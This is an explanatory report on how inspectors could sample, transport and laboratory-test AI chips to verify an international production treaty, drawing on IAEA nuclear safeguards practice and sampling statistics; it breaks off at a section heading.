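# Custody, substitution and laboratory analysis of chip samples in treaty verification

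## What a chip sample is and how a false one could enter

Chip sampling is a proposed method of treaty verification in which inspectors would take samples of a semiconductor factory's output and a laboratory would examine them to establish what the factory makes. It is part of the debate over whether states could agree to limit the production of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, and how each state could check that the others complied. Nobody has built such a system. Any version would involve three parties. The operator is the company that runs the inspected factory, or "fab". The host state is the state where the fab is located, and its government may help the operator deceive inspectors. The inspectorate is the body that takes samples and draws conclusions, and it might be international or belong to the rival state.

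A laboratory analysis, however accurate, gives the inspectorate information about a fab only if the chip analysed came from the production run it is meant to represent. The link between the chip and that run is usually called the chain of custody, meaning the unbroken, documented control of a sample from its selection to the final result.

### From wafer to packaged chip

A chip begins as part of a wafer, a disc of silicon that measures 300 millimeters across in modern fabs. Machines build transistors on the wafer and then layers of wiring above them. For most layers, a scanner projects a pattern from a mask, a plate that carries one part of the design, and repeats it in a grid across the wafer. The grid holds roughly sixty copies for the largest AI processors. Wafers move through the fab in lots, commonly of 25, and an advanced lot takes months to finish. A saw or laser then cuts each wafer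 into individual copies of the chip, called dies. Finally, a packaging plant mounts each die on a base with electrical contacts and encloses it, usually alongside stacks of high-bandwidth memory that another company made in another fab.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would start monitoring chips at fabrication and follow them through testing, packaging and assembly. Inspectors could take a sample at any of several points along that route, and which point they choose matters a lot.

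A finished wafer carries the most information. It normally bears an engraved number that ties it to the fab's records, and it shows every die on the disc, including any second design printed among the first. Fabs sometimes put several customers' prototypes on one wafer, so a mixed wafer is not suspicious in itself. A wafer is also the greatest loss to the operator, who gives up some sixty processors and exposes the test structures that the fab prints between dies to tune its process. A cut die is a smaller loss, but it may have nothing on its surface to connect it with a lot. A packaged part has a serial number and can run. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having the powered-on chip prove its identity with a cryptographic key. However, a packaged part provides little evidence about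 dies that left the fab by another route and never reached the declared packaging plant.

The samples inspectors take have to support the claim that the fab made the design it declared and nothing else. Imaging can settle the first part of that claim for the piece examined, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes showing that the hardware matches its claimed design from showing that the design has no backdoor. How closely the laboratory must look depends on the treaty's rule. Independent teardown could reveal a chip's performance characteristics, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and that might be enough for a treaty that caps production of chips above a certain speed. A treaty that requires a particular safety circuit on every chip would need much closer examination, because malicious alterations can be extremely small and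 hard to find with functional tests, a problem that *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) takes as its starting point.

One sample provides little evidence that a factory makes only its declared designs. If 5 percent of the wafers in a large output carried an undeclared design, inspectors would need to draw 59 at random for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one, because the chance of missing them all would be 0.95^59, or about 5 percent. If 1 percent did, they would need 299. Testing one die from each chosen wafer gives the same odds as testing the whole wafer, provided each wafer carries a single design. These figures assume that the operator has no influence over which pieces reach the laboratory.

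Destructive analysis, which consumes the sample, starts with removing the package. Analysts use acid if the package is plastic, or milling where several dies sit under a metal lid. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the next steps. Analysts often cut through one die to learn the material and thickness of each layer. They then strip another die layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, keeping the surface flat and stopping before they damage the layer below. An electron microscope photographs each exposed layer in small overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together, aligns the layers, identifies wires and transistors, and reconstructs the circuit as a list of components and connections. A sample may therefore have to include two or more dies, none of which can be examined again. The equipment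 costs millions of dollars, which limits most practical use to national security and supply-chain work.

### Following one wafer

Suppose an operator declares 200 lots of a permitted processor in one quarter, 5,000 wafers in all. The inspectorate asks for the list and randomly selects wafer 14 of lot 83. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) outlines a similar procedure for checking chips at data centers and storage sites, in which inspectors name a random sample by unique identifier and the operator provides access. The main weakness at this stage is that the list may be incomplete. If the fab ran another ten lots and never entered them, the draw would still be random among the declared wafers but could not select an undeclared one. Wafer 14 could then pass inspection even though the fab had hidden some of its production.

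The operator's own staff or robots will probably then fetch the wafer, because wafers sit in closed containers inside automated storage, in rooms where visitors are a contamination risk. They may bring a decoy, a compliant wafer with the number 14 engraved on it. A fab that makes both a permitted and a forbidden chip has a ready supply of decoys, since its permitted wafers are genuine and will pass any laboratory test of what they are.

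Prosecutors have already alleged a similar substitution in the chip trade. Avellar and Grunewald recount the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme showed inspectors non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. The replicas only had to pass a visual check, and a laboratory would have exposed them at once. Still, the alleged scheme involved considerable effort to show inspectors substitute hardware with the expected serial numbers.

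The inspectors put the sample they receive into a container and close it with a seal, a uniquely identifiable device that shows whether anyone has opened the container but does not prevent them from opening it. Someone could swap the sample unnoticed by copying the seal or getting into the container another way. If the sample was already a decoy when the inspectors sealed the container, even a perfect seal would not reveal it.

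Splitting a sample gives several laboratories or parties a share to examine independently. It may also set aside a reserve sample, which stays sealed unless a dispute arises. Splitting wafer 14 means giving each recipient different dies, so two honest laboratories can report opposite results if the dies differ. A party that controls who gets which die can also send the clean ones to the laboratory it thinks most likely to detect a violation.

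During transport, most interested parties cannot see the sample, and someone could exchange, lose or damage it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a proposal for auxiliary processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, includes two precautions for this stage: highly secure, tamper-evident packaging and random assignment of chips to testing facilities. Random assignment also prevents a cheat from knowing in advance which laboratory to bribe.

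Laboratory staff can confuse two specimens, tear a layer and misread it, or image too small an area. Even if they do everything correctly, the reference they compare against may be false. If the operator supplies the design file and the file already contains the forbidden circuit, the chip will match it exactly. When the result is reported, a clerk can attach it to the wrong sample number, an official under pressure can change a word, or someone can turn "the dies we examined match the declared design" into "the fab complied". A false result can also incriminate a compliant operator. An inspectorate that belongs to the rival state could plant a forbidden die or invent a mismatch, and an operator caught cheating would certainly accuse it of doing so.

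These possibilities sort into three failures, and the remedies for them barely overlap:

- **The wrong object was sampled.** The list was incomplete, or the operator handed over a decoy before custody began. Seals and escorts come too late to help, and a second laboratory will simply confirm that the decoy is compliant. Only evidence that ties the wafer to the declared run can help.
- **The right object was exchanged.** The inspectors had the genuine wafer and lost control of it, in a hotel, an aircraft hold or a laboratory storeroom. Seals, escorts and a reserve sample kept elsewhere address this.
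- **The right object was misreported.** The genuine die reached the bench and the answer came out wrong, through error or dishonesty. Independent laboratories and test samples of known content address this.

### How chips differ from nuclear material

Much of the writing on AI treaties borrows from nuclear safeguards, where inspectors have long sent samples to laboratories. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, for instance, compares a chip registry with nuclear material accountancy and argues that tamper-evident assurance of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on is a more sensible standard than tamper-proof hardware. The analogy with nuclear safeguards works better for record-keeping than for samples.

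Nuclear plants handle much of their material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas. An operator can stir a tank of solution until it is uniform, so that a few milliliters represent the whole tank. If four laboratories divide that sample, each should find the same concentration and the same mix of isotopes. A chip sample can't be divided this way, because each die is a separate object and its two halves contain different circuits. Dies from one wafer are normally copies of each other, but that is an inference from how the fab works, and a determined operator can make them differ. However, a uranium sample yields only a handful of measurements, while a die carries a pattern of billions of features that no other design shares. A single forbidden die with sound custody is therefore very strong evidence that somebody made the forbidden design.

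That same pattern is a trade secret, and it often belongs to a firm other than the operator. The companies that design most leading AI chips hire fabs to make them, so a sample taken from a fab can expose the property of a firm that is not under inspection. Karadağ and colleagues point out that the methods used to verify a chip can also extract its design secrets. This gives operators a legitimate reason to refuse a sample, which an operator with something to hide could use as an excuse.

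Chip samples are far easier to ship than radioactive samples, which need special containers and carriers that will accept them. A die is inert and weighs a few grams. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government call back randomly chosen exported chips by serial number. The owner would send each chip to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours by an ordinary courier such as FedEx or DHL, and staff there would watch for swapped serial numbers and replicas. A die is also easier to smuggle than nuclear material, because it gives off no radiation that a detector at the gate could pick up.

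### How little anyone has worked out

The published proposals suggest sampling chips but mostly don't develop the idea. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers it in one sentence, which suggests that inspectors at a fab could examine a sample of chips, possibly midway through production, to check that they contain the agreed on-chip mechanisms. For chip manufacturing inspections, the paper's table of evasion techniques lists only concealing unauthorized manufacturing capabilities, and the table doesn't mention swapping the sample.

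Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, go further. They propose that international inspectors first evaluate the chip design, then confirm that a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips implement it. The work would perhaps be done by a small group of experts from each country under strict information security. They recognize the problem of protecting secrets, but leave open who carries the chips, who holds the spares and what happens if the experts disagree. Both proposals also concern chips that must contain a governance mechanism. Verifying a cap on production would also require knowing how many chips the fab made, which no laboratory can determine from a sample alone.

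Later work has not filled the gap. The 2025 draft treaty would allow limits on total annual AI chip production, but it leaves the monitoring methods to an unwritten annex. Its commentary acknowledges that a chip's outward characteristics reveal little about what it does. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. It found fab inspections in only three of them, and none of its categories is for sampling or laboratory analysis.

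*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Ansari, in a feasibility taxonomy of 20 governance mechanisms, reports that this level includes destructive testing of hardware samples, and that Brundage and colleagues consider the top levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That judgment covers a whole package of measures, including continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, so it does not mean that laboratories cannot take chips apart. Ansari rates physical inspection of fabs and data centers as deployable now.

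No agreement in force at the start of December 2026 appears to let inspectors take chips from a fab. The US and China came closest to the subject at two summits that autumn. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, at a meeting that CBS News described as producing no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). AI chips and export controls remained in dispute (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The Pax Silica declaration, which the US and nine partners signed to protect AI supply chains, provides for five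 working groups (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The nearest existing practice is American export enforcement, whose officials can visit a foreign data center and check serial numbers. They look for chips that have gone missing after sale and do not yet use the random chip recalls that Avellar and Grunewald recommend.

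## The case for an international laboratory with a network behind it

The IAEA already does for uranium and plutonium much of what a chip treaty would have to do for wafers. Its inspectors collect samples at nuclear plants, ship them across borders for analysis and use the results to check what governments have declared. The agency calls this system of agreements, inspections and measurements "safeguards". According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025. In 2024 the IAEA carried out over 3,150 verification activities in the field, at more than 1,380 facilities and other locations.

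The case for copying the nuclear system rests mostly on experience, since states that distrust one another have worked with it for about fifty years. A chip inspectorate built the same way would own a laboratory that answers to no single government, and would use a network of national laboratories for extra capacity and to check its own work. Some of the experience may not transfer, because parts of the nuclear system rely on physical properties of uranium that chips lack.

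### The right to take a sample

In 1972 the IAEA published INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreements that states without nuclear weapons conclude under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Paragraph 75 covers samples and grants rights that differ a lot in strength.

Inspectors need no further permission to watch the operator take samples at the plant's key measurement points, where the operator measures material for its accounts. They can also watch the operator treat and analyze those samples, and get duplicates.

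The agency has to make arrangements with the state to get additional samples for its own use or to ship samples out of the country. Inspectors can seal containers only if the state has agreed to it in the Subsidiary Arrangements, a separate document of detailed rules for each country. On a strict reading, an inspector at a plant with no such arrangements could watch the operator draw a sample and receive a duplicate, but could not insist on sealing it or sending it to Austria. This gap should be short, because the two sides are supposed to bring the Subsidiary Arrangements into force within 90 days of the main agreement.

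The state can slow the process in other ways. It can object to a particular inspector, and in routine inspections it has to admit inspectors only to agreed "strategic points" and to the plant's records. These limits are tolerable because there is a procedure for dealing with obstruction. If a state keeps rejecting inspectors, the agency's Board of Governors considers the matter. The Board can also call on a state to take urgent action before a dispute is settled. Most importantly, the Board can act on a finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons, so the agency does not have to prove a diversion. A state that withholds samples therefore risks an adverse finding for that reason alone, although the Board must first give it a reasonable chance to offer reassurance.

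### One sample's journey to Seibersdorf

Inspectors at a reactor fuel plant might select a drum of uranium oxide powder. *Nuclear Material Measurement Techniques and Equipment* (Solodov, Ford and colleagues, 2011) lists the stages that follow: independent sampling, conditioning at the plant, packaging, sealing, shipment, analysis and statistical evaluation.

The drum is weighed first, because the laboratory receives only a small sample and the weight shows how much powder that sample represents. The powder also has to be well mixed so that the sample is representative of the whole drum. The recommended sample is 10 to 20 grams of powder, or a single pellet if the plant has already pressed the powder into fuel.

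Conditioning means putting the sample into a chemical form that will survive shipping. Oxide powder needs little conditioning. Uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use, is corrosive and reacts with moisture in the air, which makes it awkward to ship. One method, ABACC-Cristallini, captures the material on small alumina pellets as a more stable solid. The IAEA was still verifying this method in the field in three states in the year to June 2025.

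The inspectors then package and seal the sample. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022), uranium samples usually travel as "excepted packages", which are exempt from most of the rules on radioactive cargo. Samples containing plutonium usually need a stronger package and have to meet the rules in full.

The powder goes to Seibersdorf, a village near Vienna, where the IAEA runs its Safeguards Analytical Laboratory. Chemists in its Nuclear Material Laboratory dissolve the powder, typically in nitric acid, and measure what fraction of it is uranium and what proportion of that uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. They can measure the uranium fraction by titration, in which they add a reagent of exactly known strength until the reaction is complete and calculate the amount of uranium from the amount of reagent used. This method works on about 40 milligrams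 of uranium. They measure the proportion of uranium-235 with a mass spectrometer, which turns the atoms into ions and separates them by mass.

The amount of uranium-235 in the drum is then a simple product:

uranium-235 = mass of powder × uranium fraction × uranium-235 fraction

If the drum holds 100 kilograms of powder that is 87.5 percent uranium, and 4 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the drum contains 3.5 kilograms of uranium-235.

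The IAEA's statisticians subtract the inspectors' figure from the one the operator has already declared, divide by the declared value, and ask whether ordinary measurement error could explain the difference. If it could not, the IAEA treats the result as an indicator of possible diversion and investigates further. The statisticians also project the differences they find in the sampled drums onto the whole group of similar drums to estimate how much material might be missing from the plant.

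### What the laboratory can find that portable instruments miss

Analyzing a few grams of powder this way takes a lot of work, and the IAEA does not do it for every drum. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) describes three levels at which inspectors look for cheating. They count items and check their basic attributes to find out whether a whole drum is missing. They weigh items and measure their radiation with on-site instruments, accurate to a few percent, to find out whether a substantial part of a drum is missing. Only destructive analysis, typically accurate to better than 1 percent, can detect an operator who takes a very small amount from every drum over a long period.

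The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives the errors that a typical plant laboratory or an inspector should be able to achieve under normal conditions. The agency starts from more than 30 years of paired measurements of the same material by operators and inspectors, and outside experts review the results. The figures below are for low-enriched uranium, and each is one standard deviation, as a percentage of the measured value.

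| What is measured | Method | Target uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 | Laboratory mass spectrometry | 0.07 to 0.14% |
| Enrichment of uranium hexafluoride in a cylinder | Gamma-ray instruments on site | 2.7 to 6.7% |
| Uranium fraction of a pure compound | Laboratory titration | 0.14% |
| Uranium fraction of a powder | Gamma-ray instrument in an on-site laboratory | 1.5% |

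For a cylinder enriched to 4.5 percent, the best of those gamma-ray instruments has a standard deviation of about 0.12 percentage points, compared with about 0.003 for the best laboratory method.

Taking more readings with the cheap on-site gamma-ray instrument, shown in the last row of the table, reduces its random error but not its systematic error, which is the same every time. Suppose an operator overstates the uranium in every drum by 0.5 percent and keeps the difference, which is 500 kilograms a year at a plant that handles 100 tonnes of uranium annually. The instrument has a random error of 1.4 percent and a systematic error of 0.4 percent. Measuring 100 drums reduces the random error to 0.14 percent, but the combined error is still about 0.42 percent, so the missing 0.5 percent is barely distinguishable from measurement error.

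If the inspectors instead send ten samples to Seibersdorf, titration has a random error of 0.1 percent, and sampling the powder adds another 0.2 percent. Averaging over ten samples reduces the combined random error to about 0.07 percent. Combining this with titration's systematic error of 0.1 percent gives a total uncertainty of about 0.12 percent. The shortfall is then four times the uncertainty, or about three times if the operator's own measurements have errors of the same size, so ten laboratory samples can detect a shortfall that a hundred drum readings could not.

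No laboratory can correct for a sample that does not represent its container. For dirty uranium scrap, the target for the sampling error alone is 10 percent, about seventy times the error of the titration that follows. Accurate analysis also does not always require sending samples to Austria. The IAEA has a portable destructive method with target uncertainties of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent for low-enriched uranium, and it jointly operates a laboratory at the Japanese reprocessing site of Rokkasho.

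The central laboratory also helps keep other measurements accurate. Solodov and colleagues say it can be used to certify the standards that inspectors use to calibrate their portable instruments, and to check the operator's own measurement system periodically. The most useful lesson for chips may be that inspectors can use a slow, expensive method to find out how far to trust a much larger number of quick measurements.

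### Who does the work

The IAEA's own laboratory analyzes nearly all nuclear material samples. The network mainly analyzes environmental swipe samples, which the agency introduced in the mid-1990s to look for undeclared nuclear activities.

To check for uranium enrichment, an IAEA inspector wipes surfaces with very clean cotton cloth. Enriching uranium in a building is likely to leave microscopic particles of it behind, and their isotopes can show what the plant was making. Because a few stray particles could produce a false accusation, IAEA staff assemble the sampling kits in a clean room, and inspectors work in pairs, with only one of them touching the cloth. Inspectors can also swipe their own hands and clothes before they enter the site, so that analysts can later check whether the inspectors brought the particles in.

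The swipes go first to Seibersdorf, where the Environmental Sample Laboratory screens them for radioactivity and for elements such as uranium and plutonium. Most then go to laboratories in the Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL). The agency labels them with a code instead of the name of the state or plant, which makes it hard for an analyst to favor a friend or incriminate a rival. Some laboratories dissolve the whole swipe and measure its average composition. Others analyze individual particles a thousandth of a millimeter across, which can reveal several different activities from one swipe.

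The number of laboratories in the network varies from year to year. In August 2025 the IAEA counted 26 qualified laboratories, spread over the European Commission and 13 states, including the United States, China and Russia. Some members are close to their countries' weapons programs. Solodov and colleagues listed the American laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, alongside the Khlopin Radium Institute in Russia. This mix of members is probably the most encouraging fact about the network for anyone who wants rival states to share a system for analyzing chips.

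To join the network, a laboratory generally needs its government to nominate it. The IAEA then reviews the laboratory's methods and quality controls and tests it on material whose composition the agency already knows. After that, the IAEA runs regular comparison exercises in which laboratories analyze the same material with the main safeguards techniques. It also tracks performance at every stage from collection to result to find delays.

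The system's current workload is harder to say because the IAEA's 2025 account of these services gave no sample totals or turnaround times. The agency's 2009 figures are old but give a sense of scale. That year, laboratories performed destructive analysis on 539 samples, and inspectors took 322 environmental samples and carried out 1,983 inspections at 518 facilities. That is about one sample for destructive analysis per facility. So few are enough because inspectors do most verification by counting, weighing and using portable instruments.

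### What a chip inspectorate could copy

Some of this would transfer to a fab with little change, and some of it would not transfer at all.

| Nuclear practice | Equivalent for chips | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors watch the operator take samples | Inspectors watch staff or robots fetch a wafer | Yes, although the wafer travels in a closed container |
| Inspectors receive a duplicate | Another die from the same wafer | Partly, because each die is a separate object |
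| The agency arranges extra samples, seals and shipping with the state | The same rights, written into the treaty itself | Yes |
| The plant conditions the sample | A clean, rigid container | Yes, and more easily |
| Chemists measure a few quantities | Analysts image the layers and reconstruct the circuit | No, this needs different equipment and staff |
| Statisticians compare the result with the declaration | Analysts compare the circuit with a design file | No, this needs a new rule for what counts as a mismatch |
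| Swipes reveal undeclared activity | None | No |
| National laboratories take part in comparison exercises | The same, with test dies of known content | Yes, once someone has made the test dies |

The legal rights are the easiest part to copy, but a chip treaty should strengthen the weak ones. While inspectors at a fab negotiate over an additional sample, the operator could prepare a decoy. Extra samples, seals and shipment should therefore be automatic rights, with the practical details agreed before the first inspection. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency pays for any additional sampling its inspectors request, at least in its member states. This costs little for a spoonful of powder, but if each sample is a finished wafer with about sixty advanced processors on it, the budget could limit how many samples inspectors take.

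INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. A state can ask the agency to examine design information it considers especially sensitive on the state's own premises and leave it there. A state can also ask for a separate accounting area around a commercially sensitive process step, so that inspectors check what goes in and out. A fab could use both provisions almost unchanged. The reference design for a chip could stay in a locked room in the host state, and inspectors could count wafers into and out of a secret process step without seeing the step.

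However, these provisions protect information about the plant much more than information about the sample. When analysts at Seibersdorf test a uranium sample, they learn its concentration and isotopes, and few companies would be ruined if those results leaked. Analysts who examine a chip may learn a large part of a circuit that belongs to the fab's customer, which is not a party to the safeguards agreement between the agency and the state. A chip treaty would have to give the design company some standing, perhaps including compensation if a laboratory leaks its work. Coding the samples would not solve this problem, and it is doubtful that a code could even hide where a chip came from.

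#### Deciding what counts as a mismatch

The IAEA can tell a suspicious difference from an ordinary one because it has decades of data on how much honest measurements differ. Nobody has comparable data for treaty inspections of chips, where imaging software errors and manufacturers' design revisions can both produce innocent differences. If software misread one connection in a million on a die with ten billion connections, a compliant chip would show 10,000 apparent discrepancies. A laboratory could re-examine the suspicious places, but the treaty would still need to define how much unexplained difference is acceptable, and in which parts of the chip.

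The inspectorate could start by adapting the nuclear method of setting targets. The operators and the inspectorate could both analyze dies from the same wafers for a year or two before any result had consequences, and publish how often they disagreed. The inspectorate could also order test dies with known alterations and count how many each laboratory found. The acceptable error rate would depend on the treaty's rule, and the laboratories might never get reliable numbers for small hidden circuits.

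#### Counting what the laboratory cannot see

A bigger difference is that the nuclear laboratory helps measure a quantity. Its results go into a balance of what the plant had at the start plus what came in, minus what went out and what is there at the end. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, the balance is rarely zero because every measurement has some error, and more accurate analysis makes it harder to hide cheating within that error. An image of a die doesn't show how many chips there are, so inspectors would have to count them some other way.

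The nuclear rules for countable items are a better guide. In a facility that holds only separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the balance should be exactly zero, and the IAEA regards anything else as a sign of a problem, such as an accounting mistake. Wafers are also countable, so a fab could keep the same kind of account, from blank wafers delivered to finished wafers shipped. Waste would be the weak point. The IAEA uses the term "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for "material unaccounted for") for entries, such as discards and losses, that an operator can adjust to make its books balance. Fabs scrap wafers all the time, and some dies on good wafers fail their tests. An operator could record good wafers as scrap and sell them, so inspectors would need to see the scrap destroyed, or sample it too.

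Chips also lack an equivalent of the environmental swipe. A particle of enriched uranium on a wall is evidence of enrichment, even if the operator has removed every cylinder. A fab that has run a forbidden design leaves no dust that identifies the design, since permitted and forbidden chips can come from the same machines and chemicals. Chip inspectors would therefore lack the best tool nuclear inspectors have for detecting what a state has not declared. This also changes the network's purpose, since the national laboratories would have to share the destructive analysis, which the central laboratory does almost alone in the nuclear system.

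To have a 95 percent chance of catching an undeclared design that appears on 5 percent of wafers, an inspectorate would need to take 59 wafers from each fab in each period. For ten fabs checked every quarter, that would be 2,360 wafers a year, more than four times the number of destructive samples in the IAEA's 2009 figures, and each wafer would take far longer to analyze than a titration. A chip inspectorate would have to follow the nuclear practice of checking most items quickly on site and reserving full analysis for a few, or accept a much lower chance of detection.

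#### Whether the great powers would accept it

A central laboratory still has advantages over a purely national arrangement. It can use one method for everyone's samples, so an apparent difference between two countries' chips is less likely to result from differences in how laboratories tested them. One institution is responsible if a sample goes missing, and the network makes it harder for that institution to hide a mistake. But the laboratory would not be wholly independent of the states it inspects. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* explains that the regular budget covers core work such as inspections, while developing new capabilities depends heavily on voluntary funding and in-kind support from member states and other partners. A chip laboratory would need expensive new capabilities from the start, and the states most able to pay for them have the most at stake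 in its findings.

The most serious objection is that the fifty years of experience come mostly from inspecting states without nuclear weapons, for which INFCIRC/153 is a model. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige the United States, China and the three other weapon states it recognizes to accept inspections, so they have "voluntary offer" agreements instead. The precedent is fairly good for Taiwan and South Korea, which produce many of the world's advanced chips. Both already accept IAEA safeguards, and the agency works in Taiwan without treating it as a state. It leaves Taiwan out of the count of 191 and adds "Taiwan, China" in a footnote. The precedent is weaker for fabs in the United States and mainland China. The American offer covers all nuclear facilities except those with direct significance for national security, but the agency selects only a few of them for inspection, and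 a government could easily claim the same exception for a fab that makes AI chips. China decides for itself which facilities to offer.

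## The case for splitting samples so that each side tests its own share

Rival states that would not accept results from a shared laboratory might still agree to a system in which each does its own tests. Both sides would watch inspectors take a sample and divide it, and each would then test its share in its own laboratory. Nuclear inspectors already have a limited form of this right, because they can receive duplicates of the samples an operator takes for its own accounts.

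The inspecting side would use its share to find out what the fab made. The host state can usually find that out by asking the operator, so its own share would mainly protect it against false accusations. If the inspecting side's laboratory reported a forbidden circuit, the host state could test a die from the same wafer, which both sides had watched the inspectors divide. Without a share, it could only offer other dies from the fab, which the inspecting side would have no reason to trust.

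### Aarne and Petrie's plan for security processors

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Onni Aarne and James Petrie, probably contains the fullest published plan for testing chips that rival states would have to rely on. The plan is for "guarantee processors", security chips that would be attached to AI chips and let their owners prove to other states what the AI chips had been doing. Because a state could cheat by building a hidden flaw into these processors, an international body would oversee their production, or each key state would do so independently, or both.

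Under this plan, somebody other than the manufacturer tests every guarantee processor, ideally the international body, several member states or both. The processors are sent in tamper-evident packaging to randomly assigned testing facilities. Testers then examine a small random sample of the finished devices, for example one in 1,000, much more closely. They feed these devices unexpected inputs, tamper with them to check that they disable themselves, and image the chips in detail to compare them with the design.

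Suppose an operator has bribed one of three testing facilities, and the other two would notice an altered processor. If the operator needs to get five altered processors through, the chance that random assignment sends all five to the bribed facility is (1/3)^5, or one in 243.

Aarne and Petrie also describe a way for two blocs to use the same device without trusting each other's components. Each bloc would design and make its own security processor, the device would contain both, and it would lock if their outputs differed. Splitting a sample applies the same idea to testing. The device can respond to a mismatch by locking, but the parties to a treaty need some way to continue after two laboratories disagree.

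### What a sample of one in 1,000 can catch

Suppose there are n altered devices in a fab's output, and inspectors draw each device with probability p. One altered device escapes the draw with probability 1 − p, and all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that inspectors draw at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the probability that the sample contains at least one altered device is about 63 percent. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and figure, but in their footnote they mislabel the result as the probability that the sample contains no altered devices, which is actually about 37 percent.

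Sampling an altered device helps only if the laboratory notices the alteration. Aarne and Petrie suggest that laboratories could save money by doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled devices. If they imaged one in ten of the samples, the effective sampling rate would fall to one in 10,000, and the chance of imaging any of the 1,000 altered devices would be under 10 percent.

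Imaging can also miss an alteration. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) describes a test in which researchers compared electron microscope images of four chips with the design files. They could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the design files and searched for the differences. They found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, made with 28-nanometer technology, which is much coarser than the technology used for leading AI chips. Sampling more chips would not have fixed those misses, because every copy would have carried the same hard-to-see change. An operator who knew the laboratory's methods would also choose a change that the laboratory tends to miss.

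The formula also requires the altered devices to be among those the inspectors can draw. That is a reasonable assumption for a guarantee processor with a hidden flaw, because the cheat wants other people to accept and use it. It fails for chips made beyond a production cap, because an operator would leave them off the list that inspectors draw from.

Inspectors are also less likely to catch a cheat if they take dies in groups from the same wafer. At about 60 dies per wafer, 1,000 altered dies would fill about 17 wafers. If inspectors took one whole wafer in every 1,000, they would have only a 1.7 percent chance of getting any of those 17, compared with 63 percent if they drew the same number of dies individually. Splitting samples also requires grouping, because several laboratories need dies from the same wafer. If inspectors took the same number of dies in groups of four, their chance would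 fall to about 22 percent. Inspectors who split samples therefore have to take more of them to have the same chance of catching a cheat.

### How to divide a chip

Splitting works well for uniform material. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Bulk Sampling of Liquid Uranium Hexafluoride* (1996) assumes that the liquid is of a single quality. Inspectors cannot assume the same of chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Ashok, Turner and colleagues, 2022) points out that a dishonest fab could use a separate mask to alter only some of the chips in a batch. Destroying a few chips to test them would then not show that the rest are unaltered. There are four main ways to share a sample, and each handles this problem differently.

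The cheapest option is to give each side neighboring dies from the same part of one wafer. In an honest fab, these dies should be copies of each other. A dishonest operator could still print a different design at positions it expects one side to receive, so neither side should know in advance which positions each will get. Fabs already check for defects by optically comparing neighboring dies. Doing this across the whole wafer would probably reveal a completely different design, but would be much less likely to reveal a small alteration.

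If each side receives a whole wafer from the same lot, it has the wafer's engraved number and can choose which dies to examine. But the operator loses about 60 processors with every wafer, and two wafers from the same lot can differ for innocent reasons, because engineers sometimes process part of a lot differently as an experiment.

Cutting up a single die gives each side part of the same object, but the parts contain different circuits, and the cut destroys a strip of the chip. This could work for checking a computing block that appears many times across an AI processor, but not for finding a hidden circuit that appears once, because only one side would have it.

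**The two sides can examine one die in turn.** Each side examines the whole die without damaging it, and then the laboratory strips it layer by layer while both sides watch and copy the images. This is the only option in which both sides study the same complete object, but non-destructive methods are still weak. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, X-ray and infrared methods either need a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, or have limited resolution.

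Ashok and colleagues tested a different non-destructive method, which uses a diamond sensor to map the magnetic fields from currents in a working chip. Imaging an area up to 4 millimeters square took one to five minutes. At that rate, scanning a large AI processor in about 50 sections would take a few hours. On the programmable chip they tested, the method could detect added circuits whose trigger was as small as 0.5 percent of the total logic. If that limit applied to a processor with ten billion transistors, a hidden trigger could have almost 50 million transistors and go undetected.

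Neighboring dies are probably best for routine inspections. Joint examination of a single die makes more sense once a dispute has started, when both sides have a reason to send people to the same laboratory.

### Sharing out one wafer

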